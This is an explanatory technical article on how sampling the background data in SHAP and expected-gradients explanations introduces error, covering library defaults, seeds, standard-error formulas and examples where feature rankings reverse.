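# Sampling error from background data in SHAP and expected-gradients explanations

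## What do SHAP and expected gradients compute, and what is background data for?

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a number, its attribution, which measures how much that feature raised or lowered the prediction. One of the most popular methods is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It is based on a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. Expected gradients is a related method for neural networks and other models whose output has a slope at almost every input. Both methods compare the input being explained, called the explained row, with other rows of data, called the background data, and divide the difference in output among the features.

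*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) gives an example using a model trained on data from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict whether a borrower would default. The model used five features, which were credit score, income, debt-to-income ratio, the number of recently opened accounts and an address feature. One high-income applicant scored 0.28, too risky under a cut-off that accepts 15% of applications, while the average score over the data was 0.14. Of the difference, 0.10 was attributed to the recently opened accounts and 0.03 to the address feature (the missing 0.01 is due to rounding). Credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each got 0.00, so by this measure they hardly mattered. American lenders have a use for such a list because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires them to give rejected applicants reasons.

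### Removing a feature from a trained model

Measuring a feature's contribution requires comparing the model's output with and without that feature. But a model trained on five inputs needs five inputs, so the feature can't simply be left out. According to the SHAP library's documentation, most models cannot handle arbitrary missing values.

One could train a separate model for every subset of the features, which takes 32 models for five features and about a million for twenty. The extra models did not score the applicant, so Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, find the result unsatisfying as an explanation of the model that did.

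Explainers therefore keep the model as it is and fill in the missing input with a replacement value. The simplest source is one fixed row, such as all zeros, but zero often has no special meaning. Chen and colleagues give the example of a linear model with height, weight and gender as inputs. A man's gender gets an attribution of 0 if the data code male as 0, and −10 if they code male as 1, although the model and the man are the same. A row of averages fixes this in the linear case, but it describes a person who is half male and half female. Using many real rows avoids the need to find one neutral row.

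A reference is one row of background data, for instance the complete record of another applicant. A coalition, written S, is a set of features that keep the explained row's values. For each reference the software builds a hybrid row, taking the features in S from the explained row and the rest from the reference; *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) describes this as splicing the two. The coalition of income and credit score, say, yields rows with the rejected applicant's income and credit score and somebody else's address, debts and recent accounts. The coalition value is the model's average output over these hybrids:

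v(S) = E[f(x_S, R_rest)]

Here f is the model, x_S is the explained row's values on the features in S, R_rest is a reference's values on all the other features, and E is the average over references. If S contains every feature, nothing is replaced and v(S) is the prediction f(x). If S is empty, the hybrids are the references, and v(∅) is the model's average output over the background data. This is the base value, 0.14 in the loan example.

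### The Shapley value

How much a feature changes the output usually depends on which other features are already in place. The Shapley value deals with this by averaging over every order of arrival. Start from the base value, add the explained row's features one at a time, and record how far the coalition value moves when feature i joins. The average of that movement over all possible orders is the Shapley value of feature i, and SHAP uses it as the attribution. In symbols, with d features:

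φ_i = Σ over all S without i of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The first bracket is the share of the d! feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second is the change from adding feature i to coalition S. Chen and colleagues compare the Shapley value to an employee's wage that equals the extra profit the firm makes when that person arrives, averaged over the possible groups of colleagues already at work.

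In an example from Merrick and Taly, a moving company's model outputs 1 (recommend) if the applicant is a man who lifts well, and 0 otherwise. Their input distribution corresponds to ten background rows: five men who lift well, four men who do not, and one woman who does not. The row being explained describes a man who lifts well.

| Features kept from the explained row | Hybrid rows with output 1 | Coalition value |
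|---|---|---|
| none | 5 of 10 | 0.5 |
| gender | 5 of 10 | 0.5 |
| lifting | 9 of 10 | 0.9 |
| both | 10 of 10 | 1.0 |

Gender adds nothing if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes second, so its attribution is 0.05. Lifting adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so its attribution is 0.45. The hiring rule treats the two features alike, and the applicant has the same value on both, yet lifting's attribution is nine times gender's. This is because nine of the ten references are men, so being a man hardly sets the applicant apart from them.

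The two attributions add up to 0.5, which is the prediction of 1 minus the base value of 0.5. This always happens:

φ_1 + φ_2 + … + φ_d = f(x) − v(∅)

Adding features one at a time, in any order, takes the coalition value from v(∅) to f(x), so the changes sum to f(x) − v(∅). Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. It holds for any set of references, provided the base value comes from the same set, so a correct total is not evidence that the references represent the data well.

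Lundberg and Lee also proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that satisfy local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Missingness means that absent features get an attribution of zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before to every coalition, the feature's attribution does not fall. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes explicit that the theorem applies only once the coalition values are fixed, and those values depend on the references. Two sets of background data can therefore give different attributions, each unique for its own coalition values.

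In a linear model where feature i has weight w_i, the feature's SHAP attribution is w_i × (x_i − the average of feature i over the references), so two background samples with the same averages give the same explanation. More complicated models lack this shortcut, so the software has to run them on the hybrid rows. With d features there are 2^d coalitions, often too many to try. KernelSHAP, the library's general-purpose algorithm, evaluates a selection of them and estimates the attributions by weighted regression, which introduces a separate error, coalition sampling error. Each coalition also requires one model evaluation per reference, which is a reason to use few references.

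### Expected gradients

If a model has usable derivatives, attributions can be calculated from gradients instead of coalitions. The gradient for a feature is the rate at which the output changes as that feature changes slightly. The gradient alone is a poor attribution because it can be zero for an important feature where the model's output is flat. An older method, integrated gradients, addresses this by averaging the gradient along the straight line from one reference to the explained row. This brings back the problem of choosing a single reference. If the reference is an all-black image, for example, black pixels can never receive any attribution.

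Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors and expected gradients*, replaced the single reference with an average over the dataset. Their definition is:

EG_i(x) = E[ (x_i − R_i) × ∂f/∂x_i at the point R + α(x − R) ]

The average is over references R and over α, a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 that sets the position on the line from the reference (α = 0) to the explained row (α = 1). In practice, one draws a reference and an α, computes the gradient at that point, multiplies it by the explained row minus the reference, and averages the results over many draws. Captum, another explanation library, has a version that also adds random noise to the input.

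Exact expected gradients sum to the prediction minus the average output over the references, as SHAP values do. An estimate from a finite number of random points on the lines between the references and the explained row only approximates that total. The two methods can also divide the total differently among the features. For f = x_1² × x_2, with the explained row at (1, 1) and one reference at (0, 0), the output changes from 0 to 1 only when both features take their values from the explained row, so SHAP gives each feature 1/2. Expected gradients uses the gradients along the line, which are 2α² and α² at the point (α, α). Averaging these over α from 0 to 1 gives 2/3 for the first feature and 1/3 for the second.

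### Marginal and conditional replacement

The formula for v(S) describes marginal replacement, which takes replacement values from the references regardless of the kept features' values. Conditional replacement takes them only from rows that match the explained row on the kept features. When income is a kept feature, for example, a high earner's missing values would come from other high earners.

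Marginal and conditional replacement can give very different attributions. Merrick and Taly's second hiring model recommends every man and ignores lifting. For the same applicant, marginal replacement gives gender 0.10 and lifting 0. Conditional replacement gives each of them 0.05, because every good lifter in the data is a man, so learning that someone lifts well raises the expected output from 0.9 to 1. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional average, then approximated it by the marginal one, assuming that features are independent. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the approximation is the better definition, while Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, think it depends on the application. Marginal averages require only rows of data, while conditional averages require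 an estimate of how the features depend on one another, which is hard to get. From here on, "SHAP" means the marginal kind.

### Population, available rows and sampled rows

Both definitions average over references from a distribution, which in this literature can mean the population, the available data or the background sample. The population is whatever process generates the inputs. For a lender, it covers everyone who might apply, including people who have not applied yet, and nobody has a complete list of it. The available data are the n rows on file, typically the training set. The background sample is the m rows that the software uses, often 100. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, for example, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) used background samples of 100 rows to explain models for a credit dataset of 45,000 rows.

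The full-data attribution uses all n rows as references, and the background sampling error is the difference between it and the attribution from only m of the rows. Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024) also use the full dataset as the target in *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*. That choice is debatable because the n rows may represent the population poorly, which a larger m does not fix. Baniecki and colleagues list "reference points" and "baselines" as other names for background data.

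The first hiring model shows the error most clearly. If we draw five of the ten rows at random without replacement, half of all possible samples leave out the one woman. Gender then gets an attribution of exactly 0, even though the model recommends only men. The other half include her, and gender gets 0.10. The full-data value is the average of the two, 0.05, which no single sample of five produces.

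Hwang and colleagues found something similar with real data when they explained one loan refusal from the German Credit dataset twice, using the same trained model. The top features were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in the first run, and savings, checking account status and credit history in the second. Some of the disagreement may be coalition sampling error, which their set-up did not fully control.

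Statistical theory usually treats sampled rows as independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every draw comes from the same distribution and no draw affects another. Chen and colleagues note that SHAP attributions from i.i.d. references are unbiased, so over many repeated samples they average out to the attribution for the distribution the rows were drawn from. Drawing with replacement from the n rows, so that the same row can appear twice, satisfies the i.i.d. condition exactly. Software usually draws without replacement, as the SHAP library's sampling function has done since version 0.42. The draws are then slightly dependent because no row can be drawn twice, and this multiplies the variance of an average over m rows by (n − m)/(n − 1). With 100 rows out of 45,000, the typical error shrinks by a negligible 0.1% or so. With 100 out of 1,000 it shrinks by about 5%, and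 when m equals n the error is zero.

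## Why do explainers sample the background data, and how visible is it to users?

Explainers usually sample the background data because every additional reference means more computation. KernelSHAP runs the model on one hybrid row for every combination of explained row, coalition and reference, so the number of model evaluations is:

explained rows × coalitions × references

A model with ten features has 2^10 = 1,024 coalitions. Explaining 1,000 rows with 100 references takes 1,000 × 1,024 × 100 = 102.4 million evaluations, and with 10,000 references it takes 10.24 billion. At a millisecond per evaluation, the first job would run for 28 hours and the second for almost four months. *SHAP Computation*, a set of course notes, gives the same formula and estimates about three hours for a smaller job with 100 explained rows and ten features. Most models can score many rows at once, which makes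 each evaluation much faster, but the job with 10,000 references still needs 100 times as many evaluations as the one with 100.

The formula slightly overstates the number of evaluations needed. When all the features keep the explained row's values, the hybrid rows are identical, so one evaluation is enough. The SHAP library also lets explainers skip an evaluation when the features to be replaced have the same values in the reference and the explained row, which happens often with yes/no features.

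With more features, KernelSHAP evaluates only some of the coalitions. According to the SHAP library's documentation, the default is 2,048 coalitions plus two for each feature, or 2,088 for a model with twenty features. With 100 references, that makes 208,800 model evaluations per explained row. Using 1,000 references without exceeding that total would mean cutting the coalitions to about 209. This would reduce the background sampling error but increase the coalition sampling error, so a small background sample can be a sensible choice when the number of evaluations is limited.

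### How the cost grows in other methods

Permutation SHAP evaluates fewer coalitions. It starts from the explained row, replaces all the features one at a time in a random order, and then restores them one at a time. According to ModelOriented, which publishes R packages for explaining models, one such pass through d features needs 2d + 1 coalition values. Ten passes through ten features need 210, compared with 1,024 for all the coalitions. If the model has no interactions among three or more features, a single pass, with 21 coalition values, gives exact attributions for the given references. Each coalition value is still an average over all the references, though, so explaining 1,000 rows with ten passes each takes 21 million evaluations with 100 references and 2.1 billion with 10,000.

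TreeSHAP, the algorithm for decision trees and ensembles of trees, calculates exact attributions from the structure of the trees without trying the coalitions one by one. The running time of its "interventional" version, which uses marginal replacement, still grows in proportion to the number of references, according to the SHAP library's documentation. The running time of DeepExplainer, the library's fast approximation for neural networks, grows in the same way, and its documentation page calls using the entire training set "unreasonably expensive".

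SAGE is a global method that measures how much each feature contributes to a model's accuracy over a whole dataset. As Baniecki and colleagues point out, it uses the data twice. The foreground data are the rows whose explanations it combines, and the background data fill in their missing features. If the same 1,000 rows serve both purposes, the full calculation covers a million pairs of foreground row and reference for every coalition. With 10,000 rows, it covers 100 million. SHAP has the same problem when someone explains every row of a dataset and uses every row as a reference.

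For expected gradients, the amount of computation depends on the number of random draws, not the size of the background data. GradientExplainer, the SHAP library's version, makes 200 draws per explained row by default, so 1,000 explained rows take 200,000 gradient calculations whether the background data have 100 rows or 10,000. Supplying the whole training set adds almost no computation, but each explained row is then compared with at most 200 background rows, with the gradient calculated at only one point on the line to each. The same library's SamplingExplainer, which estimates SHAP attributions from random draws, also accepts a large training set because, according to the SHAP documentation, it only samples from that set.

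### Measured running times

Baniecki and colleagues timed KernelSHAP on the Adult census dataset, using a personal computer with an M3 chip. Explaining about 9,000 rows with 128 references took 30 minutes. They report that this was about 60 times faster than using the full data as references, which would therefore take roughly 30 hours. The full data had 9,045 rows, about 71 times as many as the sample, so the time grew nearly in proportion to the number of references.

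In smaller experiments with 1,000 rows, KernelSHAP and a permutation version of SAGE each took about ten seconds with 32 references. Using all the rows took around 30 times longer, or about five minutes. Most people could wait five minutes, so sampling is more a convenience than a necessity when the dataset is this small and the model is fast.

Because running time grows so regularly with the number of background references, a short trial can predict how long a larger sample will take. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, suggest timing a run with 100 references and multiplying by m/100 to estimate the time for m references. If the trial takes 30 seconds, 5,000 references should take about 25 minutes. They advise using as many references as computing resources allow, even the whole training set.

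Using more background data quickly becomes hard. In their own study, they explained a neural network's predictions of death in intensive care for 13,476 rows, and the training set had 31,442 rows. With 100 reference rows, DeepExplainer has to compare about 1.3 million pairs of rows. With the whole training set, it would have to compare about 424 million.

### Default settings and advice

The table below covers the SHAP library and five other packages. The shapiq package computes Shapley values and interactions in Python. Alibi is Seldon's Python explanation library, and its settings appear in *alibi.explainers.shap_wrappers*. GradientShap is Captum's version of expected gradients. The other two are R packages, kernelshap for KernelSHAP and innsight for neural networks. The masker in the first two rows is the part of the SHAP library that replaces missing features.

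| Tool | References used by default | Advice and messages |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, Independent masker | At most 100 of the rows supplied | 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 rows are "reasonable choices" |
| SHAP, Partition masker | At most 100 of the rows supplied | Same as above |
| SHAP, KernelExplainer | All rows supplied | For larger problems, one reference or a k-means summary; a warning about slow runs |
| SHAP, TreeExplainer (interventional) | At most 100 of the rows supplied | 100 to 1,000 random rows |
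| SHAP, DeepExplainer | All rows supplied | 100 or 1,000 random rows, not the whole training set |
| SHAP, GradientExplainer | 200 random draws | The user can set a seed |
| shapiq, MarginalImputer | 100 random rows | No message when it leaves rows out |
| Seldon, alibi's KernelShap | All rows supplied | A warning above 300 rows; an option to reduce them to 300 |
| Captum, GradientShap | 5 random draws | Supply more than one reference |
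| kernelshap (R) | All rows supplied | Typically 50 to 500 rows |
| innsight, ExpectedGradient (R) | 50 random draws | Random references for each explained row |

Within the SHAP library alone, recommended background sizes range from one row to 1,000. The DeepExplainer documentation is the only SHAP page in the table that gives a statistical reason for its numbers. It says that 100 references give a good estimate of "the expected values" and 1,000 a very good one, because the variance shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N references. (The standard error shrinks at this rate; the variance shrinks in proportion to 1/N.) Users can work out from this rule by what factor adding references reduces the error, but not how large the error is to begin with, which depends on the model and the data. In the intensive-care study, Yuan and colleagues found that attributions and feature rankings still varied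 between background samples of 1,000 rows.

The setting name "nsamples" can also mislead. It is the number of coalitions in KernelExplainer, the number of random draws in GradientExplainer, and the number of background rows to keep in the library's sampling function. The SHAP documentation for KernelExplainer says that more samples lower the variance of the estimates. This is true of the coalition sampling error, but raising the setting from 2,000 to 20,000 changes neither the references nor the background sampling error.

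The warnings in these packages are about speed. Baniecki and colleagues quote KernelExplainer's warning that using 110 references "could cause slower run times". It suggests using a random sample or a k-means summary, which replaces the original rows with cluster centres. Alibi gives a similar warning for more than 300 rows, but keeps them all unless the user asks for a summary. According to Seldon's *Source code for alibi.explainers.shap_wrappers*, Alibi then uses k-means for ordinary numerical data and random sampling if the user has specified categories or groups of features. Neither warning mentions that a smaller background sample may change the explanation.

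### The 100-row limit in the SHAP library

KernelExplainer lets users decide whether to sample the background data, but the Independent and Partition maskers sample it automatically. They randomly discard any rows beyond the limit set by "max_samples", which is 100 by default. The limit is in the maskers' documentation, but many users have no reason to read it. The SHAP library lets them pass a table of background data directly to an explainer without creating a masker, so they may never come across the setting.

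The limit also conflicts with the advice for TreeExplainer. A user who follows that advice and supplies 1,000 random rows gets an explanation based on 100 of them. In *Fooling SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (2023), Laberge, Aivodji and colleagues reported this behaviour in both TreeExplainer and ExactExplainer, in a passage that Baniecki and colleagues quote. The "exact" in ExactExplainer refers to its treatment of coalitions, so its results can be exact for the 100 rows it kept and still differ from the full-data attributions.

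Nothing in the output looks wrong when the explainer samples the background data. TreeExplainer checks the total of the attributions by default, but any set of references passes that check. To use more references, the user has to create a masker and raise `max_samples`.

Issue 3461 in the project's tracker is about the missing notice. It dates from no later than 25 January 2024, because a release that day included a change with a higher number. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) list the issue as resolved in version 0.52.0, released on 28 May 2026. That version logs a message when it subsamples the background data.

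Even now, most users probably won't see the message. It is logged at the INFO level, and Python by default shows only messages at WARNING or above. KernelExplainer's message about too many references is a warning, so a user with default settings learns that a large background sample may be slow, but not that the library has discarded most of the rows. Version 0.52.0 also moved a warning about large datasets into the code for interventional attributions. The release notes call the old warning "unreachable", which means no user could have seen it.

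### Partial sampling in shapiq

The shapiq package also takes 100 random rows without showing a message. The only sample-size warning in its source code is for users who request more references than there are rows. shapiq uses the sample to compute the value of every coalition except the empty one, for which it averages the model's output over all the background data. The base value therefore has no background sampling error.

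This improves the total, since the attributions now add up to the prediction minus the full-data base value. But it follows from the Shapley formula that features the model ignores can now get nonzero attributions. Suppose the average output is 0.14 over all the rows and 0.17 over the sample, and the model has five features, one of which it ignores. When the ignored feature joins the empty coalition, the coalition value goes from 0.14 to 0.17. The feature comes first in one-fifth of all orders and adds nothing in the rest, so its attribution is 0.03/5 = 0.006. Every other feature also gets an extra 0.006. With ordinary SHAP, where every coalition value comes from the same references, an ignored feature gets exactly zero.

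This calculation assumes that all the other coalitions use the same 100 rows. In shapiq, that is true if the software evaluates those coalitions in one call or if the user sets a seed. Otherwise, each call draws a new sample.

### Fixed seeds and repeated runs

Running a calculation again is a common way to check for random error, but it usually reveals nothing in the SHAP library because the function that draws the background sample uses a fixed seed. Its "random_state" is 0 by default, and the maskers have no seed setting of their own, so two runs on the same table use the same 100 rows. In the hiring example, if the seed leaves out the one woman among the ten background rows, gender will get an attribution of 0 in every run.

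The seed determines which row positions the function picks, so sorting the data differently or adding a single row can change the sample. Updating the software can also change it. Version 0.42, for example, switched to sampling without replacement, so the same seed may select different rows than before, according to the documentation. Two analysts with the same model and data may therefore get different explanations, even though each gets the same result on every run.

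To see the background sampling error, a user can draw several samples of 100 background rows with different seeds, pass each one to the explainer, and compare the attributions. If the method also samples coalitions, some of the differences will come from coalition sampling error unless the user uses the same coalitions each time.

A second run is more informative in other tools. Neither shapiq nor GradientExplainer fixes the seed by default, and Captum's GradientShap has no seed setting. Repeated runs can therefore give different numbers, which is inconvenient but lets users notice the problem. GradientExplainer also has a "return_variances" option, but it is off by default, and the SHAP documentation shows it only in the function's signature, without an explanation.

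Standard errors can give false reassurance as well. ModelOriented's R version of permutation SHAP reports them, unlike the SHAP library, but it takes the background data as given, so they measure only the variation from random feature orders. For a model without interactions among three or more features, one pass gives exact attributions for the given background data. A standard error of zero would then be correct, but it would not include the background sampling error. The kernelshap documentation makes the same qualification when it describes its results for small numbers of features as exact "with respect to the given background data".

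Readers of an explanation rarely know which rows served as references, so someone could also choose rows that produce the explanation they want. Laberge and colleagues developed an algorithm that does this by biased sampling. A simpler method is to try several seeds and report the most convenient result. Baniecki and colleagues mention both risks and hope that a better method of selecting rows, in their case kernel thinning, would leave less room for such choices.

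### Examples from published papers

Published studies use a wide range of background sizes, and Baniecki and colleagues list several in an appendix. Covert, Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SAGE in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020), used 512 background examples for datasets on bank customers, bicycle rentals and credit, and 128 for the handwritten digit images in MNIST. For BRCA, a breast cancer dataset, they used all 334 training examples, which shows that researchers do use all the rows when there are few enough.

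In *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (2021), Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues explained images that a network had classified as the digit 8, using 100 images of 3s and 8s as background data. The sample was small, but the comparison was deliberate, because an explanation based on 3s and 8s shows what separates an 8 from a 3 rather than from digits in general. Sampling error accounts for only part of the difference between such an explanation and one based on all ten digits. The same researchers used 2,000 references for a different analysis, on the Adult data.

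Erion and colleagues used expected gradients during training, where the software has to recalculate attributions at every step because the network's weights change. They drew a small number of references, k, for each batch of training examples. An error in one batch matters less than an error in a loan applicant's explanation, because later batches use new draws.

Other items on the list have less to do with SHAP. Chen and Sun (2023) took a random subset of images from each class to reduce the computation needed for clustering, and Van Looveren and Klaise (2021) used a sample of the training set to find counterfactuals, which are altered inputs that would have led to a different prediction. Baniecki and colleagues use the list to motivate their own method. It illustrates that sampling occurs in many kinds of explanation research, but it is not a survey, so it doesn't show how common any particular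 sample size is. Yuan and colleagues also cite three studies whose background sizes differed from the 100 rows in the SHAP documentation. Neither group counted how often researchers report the size of their background sample.

Lists like these probably make reporting look better than it is, because they can include only papers that mention their background data. Researchers who passed a full training set to TreeExplainer before version 0.52.0 may have believed, and reported in good faith, that they used all of it. To reproduce an explanation from the SHAP library exactly, a reader would need to know the number of references, the seed, the row order and the software version, and a paper that describes its background data only as "the training set" gives none of these.

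## How does the choice of sampled rows change a SHAP value?

A SHAP value calculated from 100 background rows is the average of 100 simpler explanations, each of which compares the explained row with one background row. A different background sample therefore changes which explanations are averaged. If the software calculates the Shapley values exactly for the rows it drew, the error from background sampling follows the same formulas as the sampling error in an opinion poll.

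### One reference at a time

Suppose the background data consist of a single reference, r. Each coalition then has only one hybrid row, so its value needs no averaging:

v_r(S) = f(x_S, r_rest)

Putting these values into the Shapley formula gives φ_i(r), the single-reference attribution of feature i. It is feature i's share of the gap between the predictions f(x) and f(r), so the attributions of all the features add up to f(x) − f(r).

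With m references, r_1 to r_m, each coalition value is the average of m single-reference coalition values:

v(S) = [v_r1(S) + … + v_rm(S)] / m

The Shapley formula subtracts coalition values from one another, multiplies the differences by fixed weights and adds up the results. The weights don't depend on the references. We can therefore average the coalition values first and then apply the formula, or apply the formula to each reference and then average, and get the same answer:

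φ_i = [φ_i(r_1) + … + φ_i(r_m)] / m

Merrick and Taly prove this in their Proposition 1 for references drawn from any distribution. Their proof uses linearity, one of the defining properties of the Shapley value. By linearity, if one set of coalition values is a weighted sum of others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, build the result into their definition of a SHAP value, which is the expected attribution for a single randomly drawn reference.

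As an example, take the model f = x_1 × x_2 with two yes/no features, and explain the row (1, 1). This is the same rule as in the first hiring model, which recommended men who lift well, but with different background data. If feature 1 joins first, the output goes from r_1 × r_2 to r_2. If it joins second, the output goes from r_1 to 1. Averaging the two changes gives:

φ_1(r) = (1 − r_1)(1 + r_2) / 2

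Feature 2 has the same formula with r_1 and r_2 swapped. Only four kinds of reference are possible:

| Reference | Share of the data | Attribution of feature 1 | Attribution of feature 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 25% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 30% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 20% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All rows | 100% | 0.425 | 0.325 | 0.75 |

The reference (0, 1) differs from the explained row only in feature 1, so feature 1 gets all the credit. The reference (1, 1) is identical to the explained row, so neither feature gets any credit. The last line shows the full-data attributions, which are the averages of the four lines above, weighted by their shares.

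Averaging the attributions from several references can give a different result from explaining the row once against the average reference. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) makes this point about DeepSHAP, the method behind DeepExplainer. DeepSHAP originally used the average input as its only reference. If half the references were (0, 0) and half were (1, 1), averaging the attributions would give each feature in our example 0.25. With the average row (0.5, 0.5) as the only reference, each would get 0.375.

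### The standard error of an attribution

Every row in the dataset has its own single-reference attribution for feature i. The full-data attribution is the mean of these n numbers, and a background sample estimates that mean from m of them. If the draws are i.i.d., the estimate is unbiased, and its standard error, which measures the typical size of the error, is:

σ_i / √m

Here σ_i is the standard deviation of the n single-reference attributions. Sampling without replacement reduces the standard error to about √(1 − m/n) times its value with replacement.

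In the example, σ is 0.426 for feature 1 and 0.396 for feature 2. With 100 references, the standard errors are about 0.043 and 0.040. In roughly two-thirds of samples of this size, feature 1's attribution falls between 0.38 and 0.47.

Halving the error takes four times as many references. The error also depends on σ_i, the standard deviation of the single-reference attributions. In a linear model, σ_i is the absolute value of the feature's weight times the feature's standard deviation in the data. A feature that the model ignores has an attribution of 0 for every reference, so it has no background sampling error. In other models, σ_i also depends on the row being explained, so the same model's explanations for two applicants can differ greatly in accuracy.

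Attributions computed from individual references can vary by much more than the size of their average. Merrick and Taly explained a prediction of 210 bicycle rentals for one evening hour. With the full test set as references, the hour of the day had an attribution of only 3. They then grouped the references by the attributions they produced. The hour's mean attribution was 140 in a group whose predictions averaged 28 rentals, and −247 in another whose predictions averaged 375. Such large positive and negative attributions nearly cancel in the full test set but may not cancel in a small sample. One sample of 100 references gave the hour an attribution of −10, with a 95% confidence interval from −36 to 15. The width of that interval implies a σ of about 130 and a standard error of about 13, which is about four times the attribution from the full test set.

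Measurements by Yuan and colleagues fit the formula reasonably well. The formula applies to their tool, DeepExplainer, because it also averages over references. If the standard error is σ/√m, the variance should fall to a tenth when the background sample grows from 100 rows to 1,000. In their intensive-care study, the variance of the attributions, summed over the explained patients, fell from 153 to 11 for age, from 271 to 24 for systolic blood pressure and from 72 to 7 for glucose. It fell fivefold for heart rate and about 21-fold for chloride, perhaps because a variance estimated from a limited number of repeated samples is itself uncertain.

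### When two features change places

The errors of different features are connected, because the attributions always add up to f(x) minus the sample's base value, and f(x) is the same for every sample:

sum of the errors in the attributions = −(error in the base value)

If a sample's base value is 0.03 too high, for instance, its attributions are 0.03 too low in total.

An accurate base value does not guarantee accurate attributions, because the attribution errors can cancel. Suppose a sample of 100 rows contains 25 copies of (0, 0), 24 of (0, 1), 26 of (1, 0) and 25 of (1, 1). Its base value is 0.25, the same as in the full data, but feature 1 gets 0.365 instead of 0.425, and feature 2 gets 0.385 instead of 0.325. The errors of −0.06 and +0.06 add up to zero, but they reverse the features' ranking.

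How often does a random sample reverse the order? For a single reference, the attribution of feature 1 minus that of feature 2 is r_2 − r_1. This equals 1 for (0, 1), −1 for (1, 0) and 0 for the other two. The ranking therefore depends only on whether (0, 1) or (1, 0) is more common in the sample. Over the full data, the difference has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.7, so with 100 references its standard error is 0.07. The order reverses when the sampling error is more than 0.1 in the wrong direction. Assuming that the errors follow a normal distribution, we get:

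| References | Standard error, feature 1 | Standard error, feature 2 | Standard error of the difference | Samples with the order reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.085 | 0.079 | 0.14 | 24% |
| 100 | 0.043 | 0.040 | 0.07 | 8% |
| 400 | 0.021 | 0.020 | 0.035 | 0.2% |

These figures are for draws with replacement. If the dataset had only 1,000 rows and the software drew without replacement, the risk would be about 7% with 100 references and 0.01% with 400.

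The difference between the attributions is noisier than either attribution alone. Some of this would happen even if the two errors were independent, because a difference contains both of them. The general formula is:

variance of the difference = variance 1 + variance 2 − 2 × covariance

When one error tends to be positive while the other is negative, their covariance is negative, so subtracting it increases the variance. For a single reference in the example, the variance is 0.182 + 0.157 + 0.151 = 0.49, where the last term comes from the covariance. Without that term, the standard error with 100 references would be 0.058 instead of 0.07, and the order would reverse in about 4% of samples instead of 8%.

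The covariance is negative in this example mainly because all the credit goes to feature 1 when the sampled row is (0, 1) and to feature 2 when it is (1, 0). When a sample has too many of one of these rows and too few of the other, one attribution rises and the other falls. Too many copies of (1, 1) would lower both attributions, but this effect is weaker.

With other models and datasets, the errors in two attributions can be positively correlated, which makes comparisons between them more reliable. For example, if f = x_1 + x_2 and the two features have the same value in every reference, both attributions have the same error in any sample, so the difference between them has no error.

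The risk of a reversal also depends on the gap between the full-data attributions, because small changes can reverse the order of two close values. If the gap in the example were 0.02 instead of 0.1, with the same spread, about 28% of samples would reverse the order even with 400 references.

The two features can tie because the differences in the example are whole numbers for each reference, but the normal approximation doesn't count ties separately. With 100 references, the order reverses in about 7% of samples and the features tie in another 2%. The table's 8% in effect counts half of the ties as reversals.

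A more serious problem arises when a few unusual references account for most of an attribution. Merrick and Taly explained a low score from a model that predicts whether someone has a high income. Capital gain had an overall attribution of −0.03. Almost all of this came from a group of 4.4% of the references, where capital gain's attribution averaged −0.70. In the other groups, the average was between −0.01 and 0.01. About a third of samples of 25 references would include none from the small group, and capital gain would then appear not to matter. Samples of 100 would miss the group only about 1% of the time, but the number of references from it would still vary a lot.

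### The worst case

The standard error describes a typical sample, but Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) derived a limit on the change in an attribution that holds for any change in the coalition values, in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*. The Shapley value of feature i is a weighted average of the values of coalitions that include i, minus a weighted average of the values of coalitions that don't. If every coalition value is within e of its full-data value, then each average is also within e of its full-data value, and the attribution is within 2e.

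An error of 2e would require the value of every coalition with the feature to be too high by e and the value of every coalition without it to be too low by e, or the reverse. Background sampling cannot produce this, because the coalition of all the features uses no background data and so has no error. That coalition has a weight of 1/d in the formula, which reduces the limit to (2 − 1/d)e, or 1.5e with two features. In the sample that reversed the order, the coalition containing only feature 1 had a value of 0.49 instead of 0.55, and the coalition containing only feature 2 had a value of 0.51 instead of 0.45. Since the largest error in a coalition value was 0.06, the attributions could have been wrong by as much as 0.09, but they were wrong by 0.06.

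Lin and colleagues also calculated how many references are enough to make a coalition value accurate. They used Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of a random sample is likely to be from the true mean when the numbers have a known range. A coalition value is within ε of its target with a probability of at least 1 − δ if:

m ≥ 2B² × ln(2/δ) / ε²

B is the largest absolute value the model can output. If the model predicts probabilities, we can subtract 0.5 from every output without changing any attribution, which makes B equal to 0.5. For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% probability, the formula then requires 738 references. For the same bound to hold for all 1,024 coalitions of ten features at once, we need about 2,100. By the 2e rule, every attribution then has an error of at most 0.1.

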